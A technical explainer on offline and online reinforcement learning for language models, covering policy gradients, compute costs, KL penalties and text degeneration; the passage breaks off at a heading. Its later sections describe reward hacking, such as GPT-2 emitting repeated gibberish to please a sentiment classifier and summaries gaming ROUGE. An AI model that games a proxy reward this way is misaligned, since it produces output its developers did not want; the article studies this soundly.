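# Offline and online reinforcement learning for language models: cost, dependence on critics, and policy drift

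## What are offline and online reinforcement learning for a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system's actions are scored and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. They aim to make the model's answers correct more often, or more to people's liking.

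In offline reinforcement learning, the developer collects all the texts and their scores before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new texts during training, a scorer rates them, and the next update uses those texts and scores. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard tutorial on the offline kind, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, largely with medicine and robotics in mind, where a half-trained system's experiments cost money or do harm. They also included dialogue, because each trial takes up a live person's time. A bad answer to a practice arithmetic question harms nobody, so for much of language modelling, offline training needs a different justification.

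### Text as a series of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match this process to the usual vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, π for short, is the language model itself, since it gives a probability to every possible next token in every state. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A rollout is one complete response sampled in this way during training, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

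$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$.

When a language model chooses a token, the next state is certain because the token is added to the end of the text. A robot, by contrast, has to learn by trial what happens when it pushes a cup. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) uses this difference to argue for offline training. It argues that a text generator has no dynamics to discover, so it doesn't need interaction to learn them. It also argues that exploration would help little, since no scorer was good enough to recognise a fine text that differed from the human-written one. The first argument still holds for a model that writes on its own, but not necessarily for one that receives user replies or search results. The second is now weaker, at least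 for mathematics and programming, where programs can check an answer that no person wrote.

Such a program is a verifier. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, used a typical one for mathematics, which gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that it can parse, and 0 for anything it cannot parse. Where no program can check the answer, developers train a reward model, which is a network that scores responses. They usually train it on pairs of responses, each labelled with which one a person or another model preferred. The network learns scores such that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. These scores are a proxy for what the developer wants and can be wrong.

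In either case, the model usually receives a single reward at the end of the response and zero for every earlier token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) therefore describes the whole response as a single action. The token-by-token view is useful for working out which part of the response earned the reward.

### Whether data is new, and who wrote it

In online reinforcement learning, new data arrives during training, while in offline reinforcement learning it does not. Data is on-policy if the current policy wrote it and off-policy if anything else did. Whatever wrote the data is called the behaviour policy, and it may be a group of people, another model or an earlier copy of the same model. People often confuse the two distinctions because the labels overlap, but they differ. Cheng and colleagues describe a rollout that is on-policy in the round in which the model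 wrote it and off-policy in every later round that reuses it, even though its text is unchanged. A training run that stores and reuses old rollouts while adding new ones is therefore both online and off-policy.

| | Current policy wrote the data | Something else wrote the data |
|---|---|---|
| **No new data during training** | True only until the first update, and only if the starting model wrote the dataset | Ordinary offline training |
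| **New data during training** | Online training that discards each batch after use | Online training that also reuses old rollouts |

Even "on-policy" is defined a little loosely. Lambert reports that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on chatbots, commonly takes between one and four update steps on each batch. By the second step, the samples come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Yang and colleagues still count PPO as on-policy because the mismatch is small. Some developers allow a larger lag by using a semi-online scheme, in which they update the copy that writes the samples only occasionally.

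The literature does not draw the offline/online distinction consistently. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the whole field by who wrote the training texts, and states that this is not the offline/online distinction. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies PPO as offline learning, along with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the method, apparently because the human feedback existed beforehand and reached the model with a delay. By the tutorial's definition, that is a mistake. The human comparisons were a fixed set, but they were used to train the reward model, and the language model then wrote new responses for that reward model to score. The delay doesn't matter either, because "online" implies only that the learner generates fresh experience, not that it does so at a particular speed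 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

### From a score to an update

The simplest way to use a set of texts is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in every text by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. It does not use the texts' scores. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "filtered fine-tuning" for the same method applied only to the best-scoring texts.

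Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity, the average reward of the texts that the policy itself writes: $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. To raise it, one needs to know how $J$ changes as the model's parameters change. Since the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, the sum turns into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

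This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample a response, find the change in parameters that would make each of its tokens more likely, and scale that change by the reward. The formula has no term for the environment because appending a token is deterministic.

Used raw, the formula is noisy. If every response scores between 7 and 9, every sampled response goes up in probability, the worse ones included, and only a great many samples sort out which should have gone up most. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, some estimate of the score to expect for this prompt. That leaves the average gradient where it was, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen, and it makes individual updates much steadier. Its refined form uses two value functions. $V(s)$ is the average future reward from a partial text $s$ if the policy continues from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same average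 once the next token $a$ is fixed. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the token did better than the policy's usual choice at that point. The advantage replaces the reward in the formula. Because the next state is certain, $Q$ of a token is any immediate reward plus $V$ of the text with that token added. So if a token has no reward of its own, its advantage is the change in $V$ from adding it.

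A critic is a network that learns to predict $V$ or $Q$, often by bootstrapping, which means learning from its own estimates at later steps. A critic is optional because one can instead sample several responses to the same prompt, use their average score as the baseline, and give every token in a response the same advantage.

Fine-tuning looks like the policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for every text, and filtered fine-tuning looks like the policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for the texts kept and 0 for the rest. But neither averages over texts sampled from the current policy ($y \sim \pi$), which the policy gradient requires to be correct. An offline learner that uses texts from another source therefore computes something different, unless it weights each text by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source that wrote it.

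### Reward minus distance

A policy that chases reward alone can end up a long way from the model that learned to write. Developers therefore commonly keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

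This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Put both terms under one average and divide by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. That expression equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

minus $\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $Z$ does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same, the best policy is π* itself: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β).

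The behaviour policy does not appear in this solution, so an offline learner and an online learner can have exactly the same target and differ only in their data. In practice nobody can compute π* directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs drop the penalty, and Lambert observes that this is common for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. With β at zero, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring responses.

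Researchers also use "divergence" to describe a critic whose estimates grow without bound or end up far from the true values. The full name for this training fault is value divergence, which distinguishes it from KL divergence, a measurement.

### Four logged answers and a fifth

In this example, the prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" and a scorer gives full marks only to a correct answer that shows its working. A developer has logged four answers. To keep the sums small, we assume the model can write only one other answer. The numbers are invented, except those in the last two columns, which follow from the formula for π*.

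| Answer | Logged? | Score | Reference model | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | yes | 0.6 | 30% | 46% | 10% |
| "About 10" | yes | 0.2 | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| "1,200" | yes | 0 | 35% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 13" | yes | 0.2 | 10% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 12" | no | 1.0 | 5% | 17% | 90% |

With β at 0.5, the best policy has an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the reference model, and its KL divergence from that model is 0.21. With β at 0.1, the average reward rises to 0.96 and the KL divergence to 2.48. Nearly all of that last gain in reward comes from the answer that is not in the log.

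Fine-tuning on all four answers teaches the model to imitate the log, whose average score is 0.25. Filtered fine-tuning keeps only "12" and reaches an average score of 0.6. A learner that uses all the scores, with their mean as the baseline, gives "12" an advantage of +0.35 and "1,200" an advantage of −0.25, so it also learns what to avoid. However, the probability it removes from "1,200" moves to other answers. Some of it goes to the fifth answer in this toy example, but in a real model it might just as well go to nonsense, and the log has no scores that would distinguish the two.

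A critic might do better by using the fact that the working in the fourth answer is sound and that "12" scores well elsewhere, but its estimate would be a guess about a text nobody has scored. The log cannot confirm that guess because a state contains the whole text so far, so two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions of this kind, and say that an offline algorithm cannot explore.

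An online learner samples answers during training. If it draws sixteen from the starting model, it has a 56% chance of getting the fifth answer at least once. The scorer gives that answer 1.0, which raises its probability, so the next batch is more likely to contain it. This requires a scorer that is available throughout training, which is easy with a verifier and slow with a panel of people. An offline learner could also have had the fifth answer if someone had sampled more widely beforehand. Cheng and colleagues draw 24 responses per prompt from the reference model before training starts, in order to estimate $Z$, and their offline variant trains on those responses as well. In this example, 24 samples would include the fifth answer about 71% of the time. Sampling in advance cannot supply the answers that become likely only after the policy has changed.

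Sampling also doesn't help if the good answer is too rare. If the reference model had given the fifth answer a one-in-a-billion chance, the online learner would very probably never have seen it, but a single worked solution by a teacher in the log would have shown it to the offline learner from the start. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that a model can learn from outside texts behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, and can use its own texts to correct what it actually does.

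## What does each one cost?

Each cycle of an online run takes time for writing responses, scoring them, updating the weights, and copying the new weights to the machines that do the writing. For runs in which these steps follow one another, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the total time as

$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(T_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{copy}}\right)$$

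where $N$ is the number of cycles. An offline run has only the update in its loop. In both cases the developer also pays for memory to hold any extra networks, for engineers' time, and for the repeated runs it takes to find good settings.

Gholipour and colleagues measure efficiency by the resources needed to reach a given quality, because a method that uses fewer resources per cycle may need more cycles. Few researchers report enough to calculate this. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey come with figures for both the resources saved in execution and the reduction in the amount of sampling that learning requires. Most published figures are for resources used per step or per token, which isn't enough to determine which method needs fewer resources to reach a given quality.

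### Why writing is slow

In online learning, the model writes its own responses and has to run once for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. In offline learning, the responses are already written, so a single run gives the probability of every token in a response given those before it. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that learning from $K$ responses of $T$ tokens takes $KT$ forward passes through the model online and $K$ offline. For eight responses of 10,000 tokens, that is 80,000 passes against 8. The paper proposes a compromise in which each token comes from the model with probability $p$ and from the dataset otherwise, which brings the expected number of passes to $KTp$.

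Counting passes overstates the gap somewhat. A pass over one token needs far less arithmetic than a pass over 10,000, and a generator can extend many responses in the same pass. The count also omits the backward pass that both kinds of training need to compute the update.

*SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory reads as the main limit on generation speed. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 14 GB of weights. An H100, a common graphics processor (GPU) for this work, reads about 3,350 GB a second, so it needs at least 4 milliseconds per token and 42 seconds for a response of 10,000 tokens, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Generating a hundred responses in parallel lets them share each read of the weights, but the GPU still has to read a separate cache for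 each response.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, includes measurements that fit this account. In a two-hour benchmark, the machine that generated text used about 1% of its arithmetic capacity and 43% of its memory bandwidth, even after the team had more than tripled its speed.

Responses also differ in length, so a system that needs all of them before it continues must wait for the longest. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a training step with Llama 3.1 8B in which half of the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, the machines were working on fewer than 1% of the responses.

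### How much of a run goes on generation

Generation takes from about half to nine tenths of each training step, and the length of the responses explains much of the spread. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests the share was 49%, or 58% when the responses contained long reasoning. In *EfficientRollout*, the mean was 64% over the first 20 steps with Qwen2.5-7B. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with competition mathematics and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, generation took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds (62%) before the paper's own speed-up.

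In all these runs the trainer waited for the generator. Many recent systems run the two at once on separate machines, and for them the hardware split is more informative than the time split. The *Olmo 3* team used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A typical step in one of its main runs took 1,000 seconds, and the trainer was busy for 125 of them. The team estimates that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training in the 32B run and 14 times as much in the 7B run. The 32B figure looks low, because the server counts and the report's estimate that the trainer sat idle 75% of the time imply a ratio of about 10.

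Other teams split their GPUs differently between generation and training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs on 24 GPUs, two thirds of which generated rollouts. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) divided 64 GPUs equally for a 15-billion-parameter model. They reached their chosen checkpoint in about 36 hours and 683,000 rollouts, or roughly 12 GPU-seconds per rollout with training included. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, covers twelve jobs that produced more than 80 million rollouts. Its GPU figures are the capacity Reflection configured, which may exceed what the jobs used.

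| Run | Hardware for training | Hardware for generating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32B | 8 servers | 20 servers | 2.5 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | 2 servers | 7 servers | 3.5 |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 2 |
| Pardinas and colleagues | 32 GPUs | 32 GPUs | 1 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | up to 1,920 GPUs | up to 8,576 GPUs | about 4.5 |

### Keeping the machines busy

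In a synchronous run, the generator writes responses and the trainer updates the weights in turn, so each is idle while the other works. An asynchronous run puts a queue between them. The generator keeps adding finished responses, the trainer keeps taking batches, and new weights go back to the generator as they become available. *Relax* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, an early system that separated the two completely.

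Asynchrony removes waiting, but the responses still have to be generated. Even after overlapping generation with training, the Olmo team found that generation alone limited the speed, and calculated that it would have to become more than 8 times faster before training became the bottleneck. The team therefore worked on speeding up generation, partly through continuous batching, which starts a new response in a slot as soon as the old one ends. Olmo's responses averaged 14,628 tokens against a limit of 32,000, so a system that held every slot open until the longest response ended could have wasted up to 54% of its compute.

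The larger gain came from in-flight weight updates, a technique from the PipelineRL system. Normally a generator finishes all its responses before it loads new weights, so most of its slots go idle while it waits for the last few. With in-flight updates, it loads the new weights partway through its responses and then continues them. The start of a response may therefore come from one version of the model and the rest from a later one.

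This leaves a cache computed with the old weights. The Olmo team keeps it. The system in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) recomputes the cache after every update. For multi-turn tasks, Beam's generator keeps the old cache until the current turn ends, then recomputes the whole context under the new weights.

In the Olmo benchmark, continuous batching raised the speed from 881 to 975 tokens a second, better handling of parallel processes raised it to 1,358, and in-flight updates raised it to 2,949. A full training run of the 7B model took about 15 days on the first version of the system, while a repeat run on the improved system took 6 days and reached similar performance. The faster system trains on slightly stale data, which hinders learning, so developers have to decide how much staleness to accept.

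### Scoring and engineering

Scoring takes almost no compute when a program only compares two numbers. It takes more when the response is code that has to be run against tests, or when another language model acts as judge. Reflection ran these as two separate services, one that executed the model's commands in isolated environments and one that hosted a fixed judge model. Human scoring is the most expensive, especially when it requires conversations with live users.

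Some responses are generated and scored without improving the model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known algorithm that uses a group's average score instead of a critic, every advantage is zero if all the responses to a prompt get the same score. The model then learns nothing from that group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. One earlier remedy was to generate responses to three times as many prompts as a batch needed and drop the useless groups. The Olmo team's system keeps sampling only until the batch is full of useful groups.

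An online run also needs more software. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists what surrounds the trainer: generation, verification, coordination of the workers, and repeated transfer of the weights. Transferring the weights is difficult because the trainer and the generator often divide the model among their chips in different ways. The two programs can also compute different probabilities for the same text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, they may pick different sub-networks for the same token even with identical weights. The Instella-MoE developers had to correct for such mismatches during training. At Reflection, the trainer ran out of memory because generated text sent too many tokens to a few sub-networks, even though the text was within the length limit.

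Offline training avoids most of this. Building a dataset of model-written text still requires a generator and a scorer, but the developer can run them once, whenever is convenient, and never has to send weights back to the generator.

### Memory for the extra networks

Some algorithms keep several networks in memory at once. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes for each parameter being trained: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A network of 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

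The table applies this to three methods, where all networks are the same size. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an offline method that learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other, and it needs no separate reward model.

| Method | Networks under training | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | policy, critic: 224 GB | reference model, reward model: 28 GB | 252 GB |
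| The same without a critic | policy: 112 GB | reference model, reward model: 28 GB | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy: 112 GB | reference model: 14 GB | 126 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results the trainer keeps for the backward pass. They also leave out the generator's memory, which holds another copy of the weights and the caches for all responses in progress. Both can be large when responses are long.

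Nearly all of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the critic. Without it, the online method needs only 14 GB more than DPO, for the reward model. If a verifier replaces the reward model, the two totals are equal. An offline critic of the same size would need the same 112 GB as an online one, and a smaller critic would need less in either setting. Dropping the critic does add some compute, however, because GRPO has to generate several responses per prompt.

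Fixed data allows a developer to save memory by computing the reference model's probabilities for the texts once, storing them, and removing the reference model from memory. DPO then needs 112 GB. An online run can't do this in advance because the model generates its texts during training.

### What the dataset cost

An offline run seems to need little compute partly because the count leaves out generating the data. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), one supervised run on a model of 4 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on a workstation with four GPUs. Generating the project's data, with repeated sampling and checks by a judge model, took three to five days for each model size, or as long as about 50 to 80 such runs. GRPO was still the most compute-intensive kind of training in the project, because every step had to generate several samples per prompt.

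Model-written data can be very cheap. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) gives a price of about 1.5 cents per conversation, or $75 for 5,000, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B and counting rejected attempts. This covers running the model but not the cost of creating it, which its developer had already paid.

Many offline datasets depend on a stronger model in this way. For the DPO stage of Olmo 3, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. Alibaba had paid to train both. A laboratory that already has the strongest model would have to find better answers by sampling and search, or pay people to write them.

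Online runs also take some compute to prepare. Before training the 7B model online, the Olmo team had it write eight responses to every prompt and removed the prompts it answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time, since it had little to learn from them.

### Using the data again

The case for offline training gets stronger with each reuse of the data. Suppose that making a dataset costs $D$, updating the model on it costs $U$, and generating fresh samples for one online run costs $G$. Then $n$ runs cost

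$$D + nU \ \text{ offline}, \qquad n(G + U) \ \text{ online}.$$

If the dataset costs as much as the samples for one online run ($D = G$), a single run costs the same offline or online. The Olmo team estimates that $G$ is five times $U$ for its larger model. At that ratio, and still with $D = G$, ten runs cost $15U$ offline and $60U$ online.

Tuning takes many runs, so the compute each run needs limits how many settings a developer can try. The Olmo team tested DPO settings in jobs of about 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours each. Its online run for the 32B model lasted about five days, and the team later extended it by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, enough for nearly a hundred of the DPO jobs. This comparison doesn't measure value for money, because the two stages do different work on the model. The team writes that the expense of online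 experiments prevented it from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms. It chose a training data mixture using the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model because it lacked compute and time.

An online run also produces a dataset, which developers usually throw away. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this data is for offline training. They used GRPO to train three specialists from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and saved about 800,000 rollouts with their scores. They then selected 140,000 of these, half of them successful, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them offline. They had also stored the probability of each rollout under the model that generated it, so they could give less weight to a failed response if the new model was already less likely to produce it than the original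 one was.

Their comparison was with on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own responses during training and the three specialists grade them token by token. On the same four GPUs, REGEN processed 7,714 tokens a second against 1,528, a factor of 5.05. Part of the gain came from freeing hardware, since distillation used three of the four GPUs to run the specialists. Accuracy was close:

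| Test | Starting model | Imitating the specialists' answers | On-policy distillation | REGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.6 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.6 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.3 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| IFEval, strict (instructions) | 49.7 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 64.3 |

The fivefold saving is relative to distillation, and the experiment has no matching figure for online reinforcement learning. The saving also excludes the three GRPO runs that produced the rollouts. This is a fair way to compare the two methods, since distillation needs the specialists too, but a developer without old runs to reuse would have to carry them out first.

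Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, separated the cost of finding good responses in an online run from the cost of learning from them. They saved every batch from online runs of 1,000 steps, then trained the starting model on the last batch alone, using supervised learning and including wrong answers. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy came within one percentage point of the online result on each of three benchmarks. In the mathematics run, the last batch held 4,096 of about four million responses. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap to the online model fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, needed the last 50 batches to come as close.

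Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of responses, and that learning from it afterwards takes little. The second stage still depends on the first, because the last batch is good only as a result of the 999 updates before it. But once a developer has run those updates, training a second model on the archive takes very little compute. Sheng and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters on the larger model's last batch. On two mathematics benchmarks, it closely matched a copy trained on fresh samples from the finished larger model.

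## Why does text degenerate when only the reward counts?

A language model trained only for reward can stop writing recognisable language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books. The only reward was a classifier's rating of how positive the text was. The model continued three unrelated passages with the same text: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its continuations averaged a score of +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive.

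### Why the best-scoring text is often nonsense

The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, which gave it no basis for scoring a string of adverbs. Reward models are likewise reliable only on text similar to the text in their training comparisons. On other text, some of their scores are too high and some too low.

If the policy samples a bad text that the scorer overrates during online training, the update makes that text more likely, and the next batch contains more like it. If the scorer underrates a good text, the policy produces it less often. So the policy drifts towards texts that the scorer overrates, even if the scorer is right on average.

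Nothing in the objective prevents this, since without a KL penalty the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring text. The GPT-2 experiment used 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^113 different strings. Hardly any are English, and there is no reason for the top-scoring one to be. It doesn't have to fit the prompt either, if the scorer rates it highly after any prompt.

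Text can also degenerate when the reward measures success at the task exactly but does not depend on the language used. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agents first imitated 5,808 human dialogues, then practised with each other for points. The points measured exactly how good a deal was, whether or not the messages were in English. When the researchers updated both agents, the messages diverged from human language, which is unsurprising because two agents that adapt to each other can succeed with any code they share.

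To keep the text from degenerating, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent as a model of a human speaker and made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. With both changes, the agent's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that the rise may partly reflect different bargaining rather than worse English.

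The agent still adapted to the particular partner it practised with. It beat the frozen model 7.1 points to 4.2, but averaged only 4.3 points against people, while the agent that only imitated people averaged 4.7 against them. People walked away more often, partly because the agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, a tactic that worked better on the frozen model.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

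Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarise news articles, using ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. They measured both the ROUGE score and the readability of the summaries, with five people rating each of 100 summaries per method from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
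|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. One, about a Formula 1 race, started normally and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It scored 50.0, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so stray fragments can raise the score without forming sentences.

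The best-rated method minimised a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, so the supervised loss had a weight of only 0.0016. The weights also compensate for the different sizes of the two losses, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already tried a different remedy, on music. It trained a network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of melody. When the rules were the only reward, the original network gave the new notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what a random choice among the 38 options at each step would give. The retrained network had therefore lost what it learned from real songs. With a KL penalty against the original network, a method known as KL-control, the melodies followed most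 of the rules and remained much more likely under the original network. Listeners also preferred them to the original network's melodies.

### How the KL penalty keeps text fluent

Ziegler and colleagues brought this penalty to a large pretrained language model and to rewards learned from human comparisons. The policy received

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a response, and π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it.

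The log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so a trainer can subtract each token's share from the reward at that token. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, do this in RL4LMs, their library for training text generators. The policy then gets a signal at the token that was unusual, whereas the task reward usually arrives only at the end of the response.

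The penalty has two parts. The term $-\beta \log \pi$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. The term $+\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ rewards text that the reference model considers likely. Ziegler and colleagues also tested the entropy bonus without the second term and got more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". So the reference model's probabilities keep the text in English.

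As an invented example, suppose a reward model gives a piece of gibberish 5 and a fluent answer 3, but the reference model makes the gibberish $e^{58}$ times less likely. For a reply of 20 tokens, that is a factor of about 18 per token. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), so

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{gibberish})}{\pi^*(\text{fluent})} = e^{-58} \cdot e^{(5-3)/\beta} = e^{2/\beta - 58}$$

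Gibberish is more likely than the fluent answer only if $2/\beta$ is greater than 58, which means β is below about 0.034. The change around that value is abrupt. The fluent answer is about 3,000 times as likely as the gibberish at β = 0.04, but the gibberish is about 5,800 times as likely at β = 0.03. Many strings of gibberish may also have the same score. If there are $e^{10}$ of them, about 22,000, together they are more likely than the fluent answer when β is below 2/48, or about 0.042.

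A safe β therefore depends on the size of the scorer's errors, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β could end at very different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically. After each batch, β rose by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and fell by up to 2% if it was below. The target was 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for descriptive text. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

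*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what good text looks like and exp(reward/β) as evidence. In this view, the best policy is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. The penalty supplies the prior, and without it the policy collapses onto a few texts.

The penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward encourages. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Human labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text in fluent English.

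### Other ways to keep text fluent

Mixing in the supervised loss, as in the negotiation and summary experiments, also keeps the policy close to human text, but it measures distance in the opposite direction. Suppose the reference model in the example gives the fluent answer nearly all its probability, and the policy moves half its probability to the gibberish. The KL divergence rises to about 28 nats, but the supervised loss on the fluent answer rises by only 0.7 because that answer has lost only half its probability. The supervised loss therefore mainly keeps the model from forgetting good text, and it discourages strange text less directly than the KL penalty does. It still restored readability in the summaries, perhaps because the same parameters produce both kinds of text.

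A developer can also restrict which tokens the policy may choose. Ramamurthy and colleagues do this with an algorithm called NLPO, which keeps a copy of the policy and updates it periodically. At each step, NLPO finds the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under the copy exceeds a threshold, and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. They tested it on writing positive completions of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. PPO without a KL penalty easily reached a high reward, but the perplexity of its text rose. NLPO with the penalty balanced reward and naturalness better than PPO did. However, because the copy follows the policy, the set of allowed tokens can change as the policy drifts.

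The simplest constraint is to stop training early. This works because degeneration develops over many updates, but someone has to notice when to stop, and the training reward doesn't show this because it is still rising at that point.

### Fluent text can still get worse

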